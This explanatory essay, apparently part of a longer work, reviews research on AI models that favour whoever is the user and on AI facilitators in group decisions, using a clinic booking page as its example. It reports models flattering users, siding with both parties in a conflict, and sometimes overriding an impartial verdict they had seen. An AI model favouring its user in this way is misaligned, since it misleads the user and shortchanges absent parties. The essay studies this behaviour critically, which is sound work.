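OpenAI's written rules for its models don't distinguish between the three people either, because all three rank equally as users. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the chain of command that ranks instructions also covers underspecified ones, especially when a model acts on its own. In those cases, OpenAI expects the model to fill in details while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. The booking page has almost no such effects until it is open to patients.

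The same account commits OpenAI to serving the user's benefit rather than its own revenue. This protects the manager, as the user, from OpenAI's commercial interests, but it doesn't stop the system from favouring the manager over the doctor.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses requests from several users more directly. It allows a business that builds a product on Claude to tell the model how to prioritize different users and how much authority each has. One user might have authority over a project's design and another over its resources, much as in a large organization. The clinic could therefore give the receptionist the final say on confirmation and the doctor the final say on protected hours.

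Anthropic also wants Claude to consider people who are not its principals. For example, when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. If only the manager has written to Claude, the receptionist is in a similar position to the other side in a negotiation. Both companies leave others to decide who has authority over what, and nobody at the clinic has done so.

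### Sixty disputes in which only the labels change

To find out whether a model favours its user, a researcher has to change who the user is and keep everything else the same. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 60 invented disputes in 15 categories, including overhanging trees, loans, inheritance, child custody and conflicts at work. For each dispute, they prepared one set of facts and then two paragraphs presenting those facts, one from each party's point of view.

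The model always read both paragraphs in full, one labelled "my side of the story" and the other "their side of the story". In one dispute, a person who cleans up straight after cooking clashes with a roommate who finds these standards too intense. For each dispute, Christian and Mazor asked the model which side it would take if it had to choose, and allowed only "You" or "Them" as an answer. They swapped the labels and the order of the paragraphs, which gave four versions of each dispute and 240 prompts in all. They averaged over the two orders, so a preference for whichever story came first could not affect the result.

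Instead of counting answers, they measured how strongly the model leaned toward each one. For parties A and B, let

*L* = ln(probability of siding with A ÷ probability of siding with B)

This quantity is a *logit*. It is 0 when the two answers are equally likely, positive when the model leans toward A and negative when it leans toward B. The measure of sycophancy is the gap

*L* when A is "me" − *L* when A is "them"

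A model that judged only the content would have a gap of 0, even if it thought A was obviously right.

The average gap was 16.10 logits for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 9.34 for GPT-4.1, a much more capable OpenAI model from 2025. A gap of 9.34 means the odds of siding with A were about 11,000 times higher when A was the user. The table converts each gap into the chance of siding with the user, assuming that an unbiased model would choose each side half the time and that the gap splits equally between the two labels.

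| | Average gap in logits | Chance of siding with the user |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.34 | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.10 | 99.97% |

The percentages would be different if one side had a much stronger case. If GPT-4.1 leaned toward A by 10 logits on the merits, a gap of 9.34 would make that lean 14.7 under one label and 5.3 under the other, and it would side with A almost every time under both. A large gap therefore shows that the label affected the model, but not how often the verdict changed.

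The models also differed in how consistently they favoured the user, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-7B leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them, and the reported error implies that its gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 8 logits. Christian and Mazor point out that these cases don't cancel out, since a bias toward the user in one dispute doesn't help a different user who faces the opposite bias in another.

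#### Telling the model to be fair

Asking a model to be impartial may not stop it from favouring the user. Christian and Mazor tried three instructions: don't be sycophantic, ignore the fact that one party is the user, and answer as you would if you didn't know which party was the user. Qwen2.5-7B still favoured the user by more than 11 logits under all three, and GPT-4.1 did so by 2.5 to 6.6 logits under two of them.

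Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it overcorrect, to an average gap of −5.94. In the evenly balanced dispute, that would mean siding with the user only about 5% of the time. A manager who adds "don't just take my side" might therefore get a page that puts every booking on hold, as the receptionist wanted, without anyone having considered whether bookings should need approval.

A second part of the study suggests that such instructions fail because GPT-4.1 can't work out what it would have answered if it hadn't read part of the prompt. This part used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed by 3.85 logits on average from those it gave when the prompt left out these details. When the researchers told it to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender, the difference grew to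 9.24. It was still 7.25 when a rewritten prompt without race and gender was placed in the same conversation.

#### Asking a copy that doesn't know who the user is

People can't forget what they know in order to judge more fairly, but a developer can send a shorter prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. In the copy's prompt, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with randomly lettered labels, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They then gave the copy's verdict to the original model before it answered. They call this *self-blinding*.

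GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict in 79% of cases, slightly more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). The paper reports 94% and 89% for Qwen2.5-7B, but these figures are inconsistent with its overall rate of 85%, since an average can't be lower than both of its parts. Sycophancy fell well below its level under any of the instructions, but it remained statistically significant.

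Christian and Mazor take the uneven deference to mean that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had seen an impartial verdict and overrode it. The transcript shows the override, which helps anyone checking the model's work. But the original model need not have intended to favour the user. It still knew which party was the user when it gave its final answer, so the same bias could have affected that answer too.

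The remedy also depended on help from the researchers. When the models could consult a copy on their own, they rarely did so in these disputes, and they often sent it too little information. The manager could do this manually by pasting the wishes of "Person D" and "Person Q" into a conversation without saying who is asking. The conversation has to be new, and the manager has to know what Person Q wants.

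### Models that clear both parties

People who bring a conflict to a chatbot usually describe only their own side. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from QUARE's) tested how models judge such one-sided accounts. It used posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's perspective. Eleven models then judged each version separately, answering only "guilty" or "not guilty".

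On average, the models cleared both parties to the same conflict in 48% of pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. Cheng and colleagues call this *moral sycophancy* and argue that a person with consistent values would support only one side.

#### Favouring the user or believing the story

A model may also clear both parties because it is lenient, and it might be just as lenient toward a stranger. If it cleared 70% of all narrators, regardless of who was telling the story, and its two verdicts were independent, it would clear both members of a pair about 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

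One remedy that Cheng and colleagues tried helps separate the two explanations. They rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the story was about somebody else rather than the user. If models had cleared people mainly because they were the user, this change should have sharply reduced how often they did so.

| | Cleared both parties | | Emotionally validated both parties | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
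| | First person | Third person | First person | Third person |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

The models offered much less comfort when the stories were rewritten to be about somebody else, but their verdicts hardly changed. This suggests they cleared both parties mostly because each story, taken alone, made its narrator look reasonable. The evidence isn't conclusive, because on other questions some models kept replying to "you" after the rewrite, apparently because they still took the person in the story to be the user.

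A careful human might make the same mistake. Reddit's readers had judged the original posts, whereas GPT-4o wrote the second story from the perspective of the person at fault, who has reason to play down what they did. Two people who each read only one account could easily clear both narrators without being sycophantic.

The test is closer to the clinic's first request than the 60 disputes are, because the model gets only one person's account. It shows that such an account is often enough to make a model side with that person. It is weaker evidence that the model would still side with the manager after reading the receptionist's account.

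#### Newer models and consumer apps

Researchers mostly test models through companies' developer interfaces (APIs), but the manager would probably use an ordinary app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two using 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs. They submitted each story once through the API and three times through the app, always in a fresh conversation, and collected the app's answers in April and May 2026. The table shows their results alongside those of Cheng and colleagues for older models from the same companies.

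| Share of pairs in which both parties were cleared | Older model, API | Newer model, API | Newer model, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 11% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 21% |
| Anthropic | 15% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 22% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 38% |
| OpenAI | 22% (GPT-5) | 20% (ChatGPT-5.3) | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 65% (DeepSeek-V3) | 82% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 43% |

The newer models were not consistently better than the older ones, though the samples differ and the newer models aren't always direct successors. Three of the four cleared both parties about twice as often in the app as through the API. The results were stable, since all three attempts in the app agreed for 91% of the pairs.

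An app can add its own instructions, safety checks and choice of model, and Klem and Peters can't tell which of these made the difference. They suggest that DeepSeek's app may have done much better because Chinese culture's emphasis on social harmony favours consistent judgments. This explanation is hard to accept, because the model behind the API comes from the same company and cleared both parties 82% of the time. A clinic that reads about a model's low score in a research paper may find that the app its manager uses is more agreeable than the version tested.

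Reasoning at length before answering may reduce moral sycophancy. In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Alexis Wang (2026) extended the ELEPHANT test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons this way, and found less moral sycophancy.

The comfort that models offer is harder to measure than their verdicts because it requires judging whether a reply is too supportive. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and reported that it agreed with the majority of three human experts in at least 83% of cases. When Klem and Peters had two people check the same kind of judgment, each agreed with GPT-4o in only 59% to 70% of cases. The finding that models clear both parties is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a judge.

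#### Consequences for the person who isn't there

A verdict in the user's favour can also change how the user treats the other party. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, describes three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Cheng and colleagues report that people whose actions the model had validated were less likely to take responsibility and apologize.

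If that applies to workplaces, a manager who tells a chatbot about "a receptionist who slows everything down" may be less inclined to talk to the receptionist afterwards. The two would then be less likely to have the conversation that could settle how the page confirms bookings, whatever the model builds.

#### Where the tendency comes from

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to the stage of training in which people compare two replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in several datasets, where the preferred replies were more validating than the rejected ones. But the difference was modest, such as 38% against 33% in replies to requests for advice.

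Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the explanation on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. On questions from ELEPHANT, the models scored between 41% and 53% for sycophancy when they had learned only to predict text. After the next stage, which trained them on examples of instructions and good replies, they scored between 75% and 84%. The final stage, training on preferences, changed the scores by at most 4 points.

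These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial ones may develop differently. But the result makes sense, because the training stage that raised the scores also teaches a model to do what its user asks, and the training examples rarely include another person who wants something different.

### Why the existing tests don't settle the clinic's case

None of these experiments tests a request that one member writes for a group that disagrees. Christian and Mazor gave the model both sides and asked for a verdict. Cheng and colleagues, and later Klem and Peters, also asked for a verdict but gave only one side. The clinic's manager, by contrast, asks for a booking page and doesn't mention the disagreement.

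If the page then confirms every booking immediately, the model may have given the manager's wishes more weight because the manager is the user, or the prompt may not have included the receptionist's wish to approve bookings. An instruction to be impartial might reduce the favouritism, but it can't solve the problem if the receptionist's wish is missing from the prompt.

An experiment could measure the two effects separately by giving a model the same task in four forms:

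| What the prompt contains | Who is typing | Pages with instant confirmation (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the manager's wish | Manager | 95% |
| Both wishes | Manager | 70% |
| Both wishes | Nobody named as the user | 55% |
| Both wishes | Receptionist | 40% |

With these figures, the manager's request gets instant confirmation 40 percentage points more often than if the model knew what both people wanted but not who was asking. Of those, 25 points disappear when the prompt includes the receptionist's wish, so they come from missing information. The other 15 come from favouring whoever is typing, as the last row confirms. Real figures might be very different. If most of the gap came from missing information, adding the receptionist's view to the prompt would make more sense than training sycophancy out of the model.

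How the second wish enters the prompt might matter too. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and then tried to change their answers. In one experiment, they attributed the same earlier answer to the user, another AI or the model itself, and the models generally gave it the most weight when it was presented as their own. So if a model has already drafted a page with instant confirmation, it may give less weight to a later request for approval because it favours its own draft, in addition to any tendency to favour the manager.

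In another experiment, a model discussed a dilemma with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. The more capable models tended to resist when two of the three copies opposed them but gave way when all three did. The discussion was artificial, and people at a clinic aren't copies of one another, but the result suggests that even a single line from the receptionist could matter, because without it the request looks unanimous.

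### The case for following the requester

A model that does what the manager asks may be doing what it should. Groups often let one person deal with outsiders so that the others don't have to. A software team does this openly when it names a product owner, and so does a clinic whose members agree that the manager chooses how booking works. If the model then required the receptionist's input, it would be ignoring the group's own decision.

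Some requests also call for taking the user's side. If the receptionist asks for help with an argument for approving bookings, the model should build the best honest argument it can, even though it hasn't heard from the manager. The participants in the 60 disputes instead asked who was right, and a model answering that question should not favour the user.

#### Apparent authority

Contractors faced this problem long before language models existed, and the law of agency gives them some protection. A person has *actual authority* if the principal has authorized them to act, and *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes they are authorized because of something the principal said or did. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American agency law, defines apparent authority in roughly this way.

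The English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964) closely resembles the clinic's. A property company's board had never appointed a managing director, but it let one of the directors act as if he were one. He hired a firm of architects, and the company later refused to pay them, arguing that he had no authority to hire them. The Court of Appeal made the company pay because the board, by letting him run the business, had led the architects to believe that he had that authority.

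If the receptionist and the doctor have watched the manager order the clinic's software for years, a developer can reasonably assume that the manager is allowed to order a booking page too. The developer doesn't need to interview everyone first. Few people would take on small jobs if they had to do that, and the staff can tell better than the developer when the manager has gone too far, and say so.

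Two features of the doctrine limit how far a language model can rely on it. First, the outsider's belief that the agent has authority must come from the principal. In the architects' case, Lord Justice Diplock explained that an outsider can't rely on the agent's own claim to have authority. A developer may have met the receptionist and seen how the clinic works, but a model often has only the manager's "we" to go on. A setting in which the clinic itself names the manager as in charge of bookings would be much better evidence.

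The doctrine also decides who bears the loss, not what the principal wanted. The property company had to pay for the architects' work whether or not its board liked the plans. The clinic might likewise owe the developer for a page that two of its three members would never have ordered. Groups are not billed when a model misjudges what they wanted, so the question of who bears the loss, which the law answers best, matters least here.

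Living together doesn't give one person general authority to act for the other. In *Debenham v Mellon* (1880), the House of Lords decided that a husband didn't have to pay for clothes his wife had bought on credit. He had forbidden her to use his credit, and although the shop didn't know that, he had never given it reason to think she could. An assistant that plans a family's budget for one parent is in much the same position as the shop, and would be unwise to assume the other parent has agreed.

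#### What it costs to ask

Checking with everybody takes time, and most requests don't justify it. Let *p* be the chance that an absent member would object, *q* the chance that asking would bring the objection out, *L* the time lost if it comes out only later, and *c* the time that asking takes. Asking saves time on average if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose asking both the receptionist and the doctor takes the clinic 15 minutes, and rebuilding a page that one of them can't accept takes six hours. Asking is worthwhile if *p* × *q* is above about 4%. If a quick question brings out only half of all objections, the chance of an objection has to be above about 8%, which it surely is at this clinic. For a reminder message that takes five minutes to rewrite, asking isn't worthwhile even if somebody is certain to object, because it would take longer than the correction.

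The formula adds up everyone's time, but the manager may count only their own. The manager has to chase two busy colleagues now, while much of the six hours will fall on the receptionist, who has to sort out the wrong bookings. A manager who ignores the receptionist's time will ask too rarely, and a model that leaves the choice entirely to the manager will repeat the mistake.

### Where the case stops

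The arguments for following the requester are strong when the manager wants a draft, because the receptionist and the doctor can still reject it. The model should state its assumptions, for example that the page confirms bookings without approval, so the manager can pass them on with the draft.

They become weaker if the manager wants the model to publish the page and open the calendar to patients. The group's silence is then no safeguard, because patients may book the protected hours before the doctor knows the page exists. The time lost in the formula above is much larger, and it includes the patients' time. The model therefore has good reason to ask whether the others have seen the page, even if it has no sign that they disagree.

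A sign of disagreement in the prompt is a reason to doubt the manager's authority. Suppose the manager pastes in an old email in which the doctor writes, "Please stop putting patients in my Thursday slots." The model doesn't have to obey the email, but the email is evidence that the doctor objects, and an outsider who has reason to doubt an agent's authority can't keep relying on appearances. If the manager also writes "we've all agreed on this", the model should mention the email and ask whether the doctor has since changed their mind, which may well be the case.

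A person's authority can also depend on the subject of the request. The manager's authority to choose software may not extend to the doctor's hours, even if both come under "booking settings". The model can go ahead with the software and leave the doctor's hours for the group to decide.

None of this gives the model a reason to take the receptionist's side. It knows even less about the receptionist's wishes than about the manager's, and may imagine an objection that nobody has. GPT-4.1's shift against its own user shows how easily trying to be fair can go wrong in this way. The model would do better to look for the missing view and present it as a guess. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted a user's framing much less often when the prompt told it to generate two opposite perspectives. They also warn that users may not want two opposing answers, particularly on sensitive topics.

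For a booking page, the second perspective could be one sentence at the end of the draft: "Whoever handles the phone may want to check new patients' bookings first." If the receptionist has already agreed, the manager can quickly dismiss it. Otherwise, the manager has something specific to ask the receptionist.

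## Experiments with groups that have an AI facilitator

If the manager, the receptionist and the doctor meet before anyone briefs the developer, an AI system could facilitate, as a person does in a WinWin negotiation. It might draw out what each of them wants and show them where they disagree while the plan is still easy to change. MAP's testers each worked alone, but several experiments have now put an AI system into a live discussion among real people.

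### Facts that only one member knows

The two largest experiments use a *hidden-profile task*, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. A group has to choose among a few options. Every member receives some facts about the options, but other facts go to only one or a few members, so people who rely on the facts they were given will often pick the wrong option. The best option becomes clear only when the members pool what they know.

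In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose one of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on each of ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. All the members saw four of these attributes, and each saw two more that nobody else did. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings.

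| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, and only the combined list shows that A is best. Groups often fail to assemble that list. They spend more time on facts that everyone already has, and people tend to mention facts that support their own favourite. Groups do much better when every member has all the facts from the start, so the choice itself is not especially hard.

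The clinic has facts like these too. Perhaps only the receptionist knows how often new patients choose the wrong type of appointment, and only the manager knows how many people book elsewhere when they have to wait for an answer.

### More facts but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026; first released August 2025) reports an experiment with 281 groups of five people recruited online. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event, using 30 facts spread across the members. With one point added for each fact in a city's favour and one subtracted for each fact against it, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But Myloria came first on each member's own sheet of facts, so all five began by leaning toward the same wrong city.

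About 70 groups worked in each of four conditions: no help, a single message at the start that encouraged members to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons, and neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

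| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Eldoron led on the facts mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, in the same number of messages. GPT-4o seems to have raised the number of facts mainly by calling on quiet members. It addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

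The groups still chose no better. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% range for the effect of GPT-4o, compared with no help, runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. The extra facts hardly changed how often the facts mentioned favored Eldoron overall. Even when those facts did favor Eldoron, many groups chose another city, and information about Myloria was more strongly associated with their choices than information about Eldoron was. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members may have kept judging new facts in light of their first impression.

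Participants rated GPT-4o above the human facilitators for drawing out and summarizing information, but found it more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for a human facilitator's. Some people welcomed the prompts to speak, while one felt the facilitator had "singled me out". A receptionist who is already wary of contradicting the manager might feel singled out too.

### A facilitator that helped groups agree

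Córdova and colleagues reported a better result with 138 groups of three. A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, GPT-5 wrote privately to each member, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group. It could summarize the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or act as devil's advocate by making the case for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. After each new message, the model scored the helpfulness of each option from 0 to 100, and the system posted the highest-scoring one only if its score was above 70. The model saw the ratings only if somebody mentioned them in the chat.

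A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A. Fifteen of the 46 groups without a facilitator were correct (33%), compared with 26 of 46 (57%) in each of the facilitated conditions. The odds of success were therefore 2.7 times as high with a facilitator (26 to 20) as without one (15 to 31). The difference is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the improvement could be anything from slight to very large.

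A result counted as correct only if the vote was unanimous, so a facilitator could raise the score just by getting more groups to agree. Córdova and colleagues report how much each kind of facilitation raised the odds of unanimity, and the counts in the table's first row follow from those figures.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that voted unanimously | 23 of 46 | 37 of 46 | 38 of 46 |
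| Groups that voted unanimously for A | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Share of unanimous groups that chose A | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous groups chose the right candidate about two thirds of the time in every condition. Facilitation mostly changed whether a group agreed, not how well it chose. This was still useful, since groups with the private facilitator produced 14 more unanimous votes than groups without help, 11 of them for the right candidate.

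The transcripts only partly support the idea that these groups agreed because they had pooled more facts. When the facilitator messaged the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about candidate A, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. When it messaged members privately, they revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet these groups were correct just as often. In 27 of the 46 groups with private messages, only one member ended the discussion with information that put A ahead. Twelve of those 27 groups still voted unanimously for A, which means two members went along with a colleague without having seen why the colleague was right.

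Members preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight survey questions. One person who had a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". People at the clinic would have more reason to dislike this, because the manager might wonder what the assistant was telling the receptionist.

### Why the results differ

Córdova and colleagues credit the design of their facilitator, which targeted three known obstacles and spoke only when a message seemed likely to help. GPT-5 was also a stronger model than GPT-4o. Another advantage was that the shared facilitator's instructions listed which attributes each member had private information about, though not the ratings, so it could ask the right person about funding. An assistant at the clinic would have no such list, and to write one, somebody would already have to know what the receptionist and the doctor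 had kept to themselves.

The task was probably also easier. One member of every group favoured the right candidate from the start, and the three members could discover in their first few messages that they disagreed. In the study by Alsobay and colleagues, all five members favoured Myloria, so they had little reason to question their choice. Early agreement is the more worrying case for the clinic, since the manager's colleagues may all say yes to "a booking page".

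The hiring groups also knew that the candidate with the most exceptional ratings was the right one, and each member could earn a $1.50 bonus if all three chose that candidate. The groups choosing a city received a flat fee, and the researchers used the points to judge their decision. Somebody who cared more about transport than tourism could reasonably weigh the facts differently.

Finally, the experiments measured success differently. Alsobay and colleagues recorded the city that most members reported as the group's decision, and in 254 of their 281 groups, every member named the same city. If a facilitator mainly helps people agree, this measure would show almost no benefit. The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so neither can show which difference mattered most.

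### Pooling facts and settling wishes

Some of the clinic's disagreements may come from missing facts. The manager may accept that the receptionist should approve new patients' bookings after learning that one new patient in five books the wrong type of appointment. In that case, a facilitator would help by getting the receptionist to mention the figure.

The doctor's protected hours are a different case, because all three could know exactly how many slots the hours use and how long the test results take, and still disagree about whether the clinic should keep the hours free. No hidden-profile task contains such a disagreement, since the members all want to find the best candidate or city, and the researchers decided in advance which one that is. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether their facilitator would help when there is no correct answer.

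Without a correct answer, a unanimous vote at the clinic also wouldn't show whether the receptionist had been persuaded or had given up. A better measure would be whether each member could say afterwards what the other two wanted, but neither experiment tested this.

### Speaking against people with more power

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), a different team from MAP's, came closer to studying a conflict of wishes in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a team leader and a contractor. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to make a bold choice, so the two sides usually preferred different options. The juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, but everyone received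 the same amount.

Every group did one task without AI and the other with one of two systems based on GPT-4o. In twelve groups, the AI questioned the majority's view every eight messages. In the other twelve, the AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about these private messages, so they could not tell when an objection came from the junior.

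| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Psychological safety, or feeling able to disagree openly, fell by about a point, although the private channel was supposed to increase it. Juniors also felt less influential. Seniors often disregarded the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did juniors no harm when the AI was making its own counterargument, but when it relayed a junior's opinion, the junior watched the group ignore that opinion. Some also found it tiring to follow the discussion while deciding what to send and waiting for the AI's next turn.

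Lee and colleagues say the private channel increased participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors did not send more messages, and although they typed more, the increase was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Only twelve juniors used each system, so the averages are also rather uncertain. The counterarguments made juniors feel better but did not give them much more say, since about 80% of all decisions followed the seniors' preference.

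The hidden channel has a more basic flaw for a group that needs to find out what it disagrees about. If the AI presents the receptionist's objection to the manager as its own thought, the manager still doesn't know that the receptionist objects. Bratman and Gilbert both hold that members who share an intention must have access to one another's attitudes, and the hidden channel is designed to prevent that.

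### A proxy that speaks aloud

SecondVoice makes unspoken objections more prominent in the discussion. Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Can You Say This for Me?* and built it for people in the same room who wear mixed-reality headsets. A member privately chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, picks a topic, and selects one of three points a language model has drafted. A virtual character called Bob, whom everyone can see at the table, then raises his hand and makes the point without saying who chose it. Everyone knew that the points came from members of the group, which the seniors in the Korean study did not know.

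Sixteen students in four groups of four used Bob for one discussion and an anonymous text board for another. Eight said they had used Bob for something they didn't say aloud, compared with three for the board. With so few people, the difference is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.0625). The logs contain 13 statements by Bob, all from five participants. Three of these statements, but none of the six posts on the board, led to exchanges among several speakers, such as one about whether the survivors of a shipwreck had enough water. One student used Bob to raise a point, saw the others take it up, and then joined in directly.

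The students also described several problems:

- Bob sometimes spoke after the group had moved on, because choosing a point and waiting for a pause took time.
- One student worried that somebody else might take the credit for a good idea.
- The system reworded a point after its author had confirmed it, and once expanded it into a longer claim that the author considered only partly right.
- As one group began to dismiss Bob, a student whose opinion he was voicing felt uncomfortable.

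The drafted points could also influence what people said. One student kept refreshing the list but found the new suggestions too similar to the old ones. If the receptionist has only a vague worry about instant confirmation, the three options on the screen may determine which objection the manager hears. The clinic's staff would also have little anonymity, because only two people could have asked Bob to object to the manager's plan. One of the students worked out who was behind a statement by noticing who wasn't speaking.

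### Where the agent appears on the screen

Designers also have to decide how present an AI agent should be. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 pairs of people in video calls with a voice agent that could also try to persuade them. It compared three arrangements, in which the agent sat at a virtual table and spoke without waiting to be asked, stayed beside the table until someone invited it in, or was available only in a private breakout room.

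When the agent was in the shared space, the pairs cooperated more and examined its contributions more critically. But they also felt socially obliged to respond to it, which gave it more chances to influence them. When the agent was in a private room, each person decided which of its ideas to bring back. This protected the conversation from the agent but also made people more competitive, because they used the agent to strengthen their own positions. They didn't notice its attempts to persuade them, because these seemed to confirm what they already thought.

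People normally use chatbots privately today. The manager and the receptionist might each consult one the evening before the meeting, and both could arrive with better arguments but less willing to change their positions. A shared agent would at least let each of them hear what it tells the other. However, the study tested pairs, which can't form a majority against one member, so it doesn't show how a visible agent would affect a group of three.

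### Simulated travellers

Recruiting groups is expensive, so some researchers simulate them instead. Kikuta's *AI Tour Meeting* (July 2026) is a system in which three copies of a small language model, given different personalities and travel wishes, plan a day trip by making proposals and voting on them. Kikuta set up 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict and ran each one three times, rotating the participants through the speaking positions.

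When the travellers wanted similar things, speaking order made no significant difference. When their wishes were mixed or conflicting, proposals from the second and third speakers were accepted significantly more often than those from the first. In the voting examples, the last version to enter won because of how majorities divided, but Kikuta suggests that later speakers did better here because they had already heard the others' reactions and could adapt their proposals. Most of the first speakers' successful proposals came after they had asked the others what they wanted.

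In a separate set of meetings, travellers with conflicting wishes also reached agreements that left some of them unhappy. When wishes conflicted, 94% of the meetings ended in consensus, but 11% of the travellers had a satisfaction score of 4 or less out of 10. One of them, called Elena, gave in after her proposals were repeatedly rejected and another traveller urged her to finish.

Simulated participants provide weaker evidence than even a small group of students. Another language model wrote their wishes before the meeting, so they all arrived with their views already formed. Elena risked nothing by holding out and would never take the trip, and a language model judged how satisfied she was. The speaking-order effect may also reflect how this model uses earlier messages in its input, which could differ from how people listen. The result is best treated as a hypothesis to test on real groups,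 for instance by having the manager ask the other two what they want before proposing anything.
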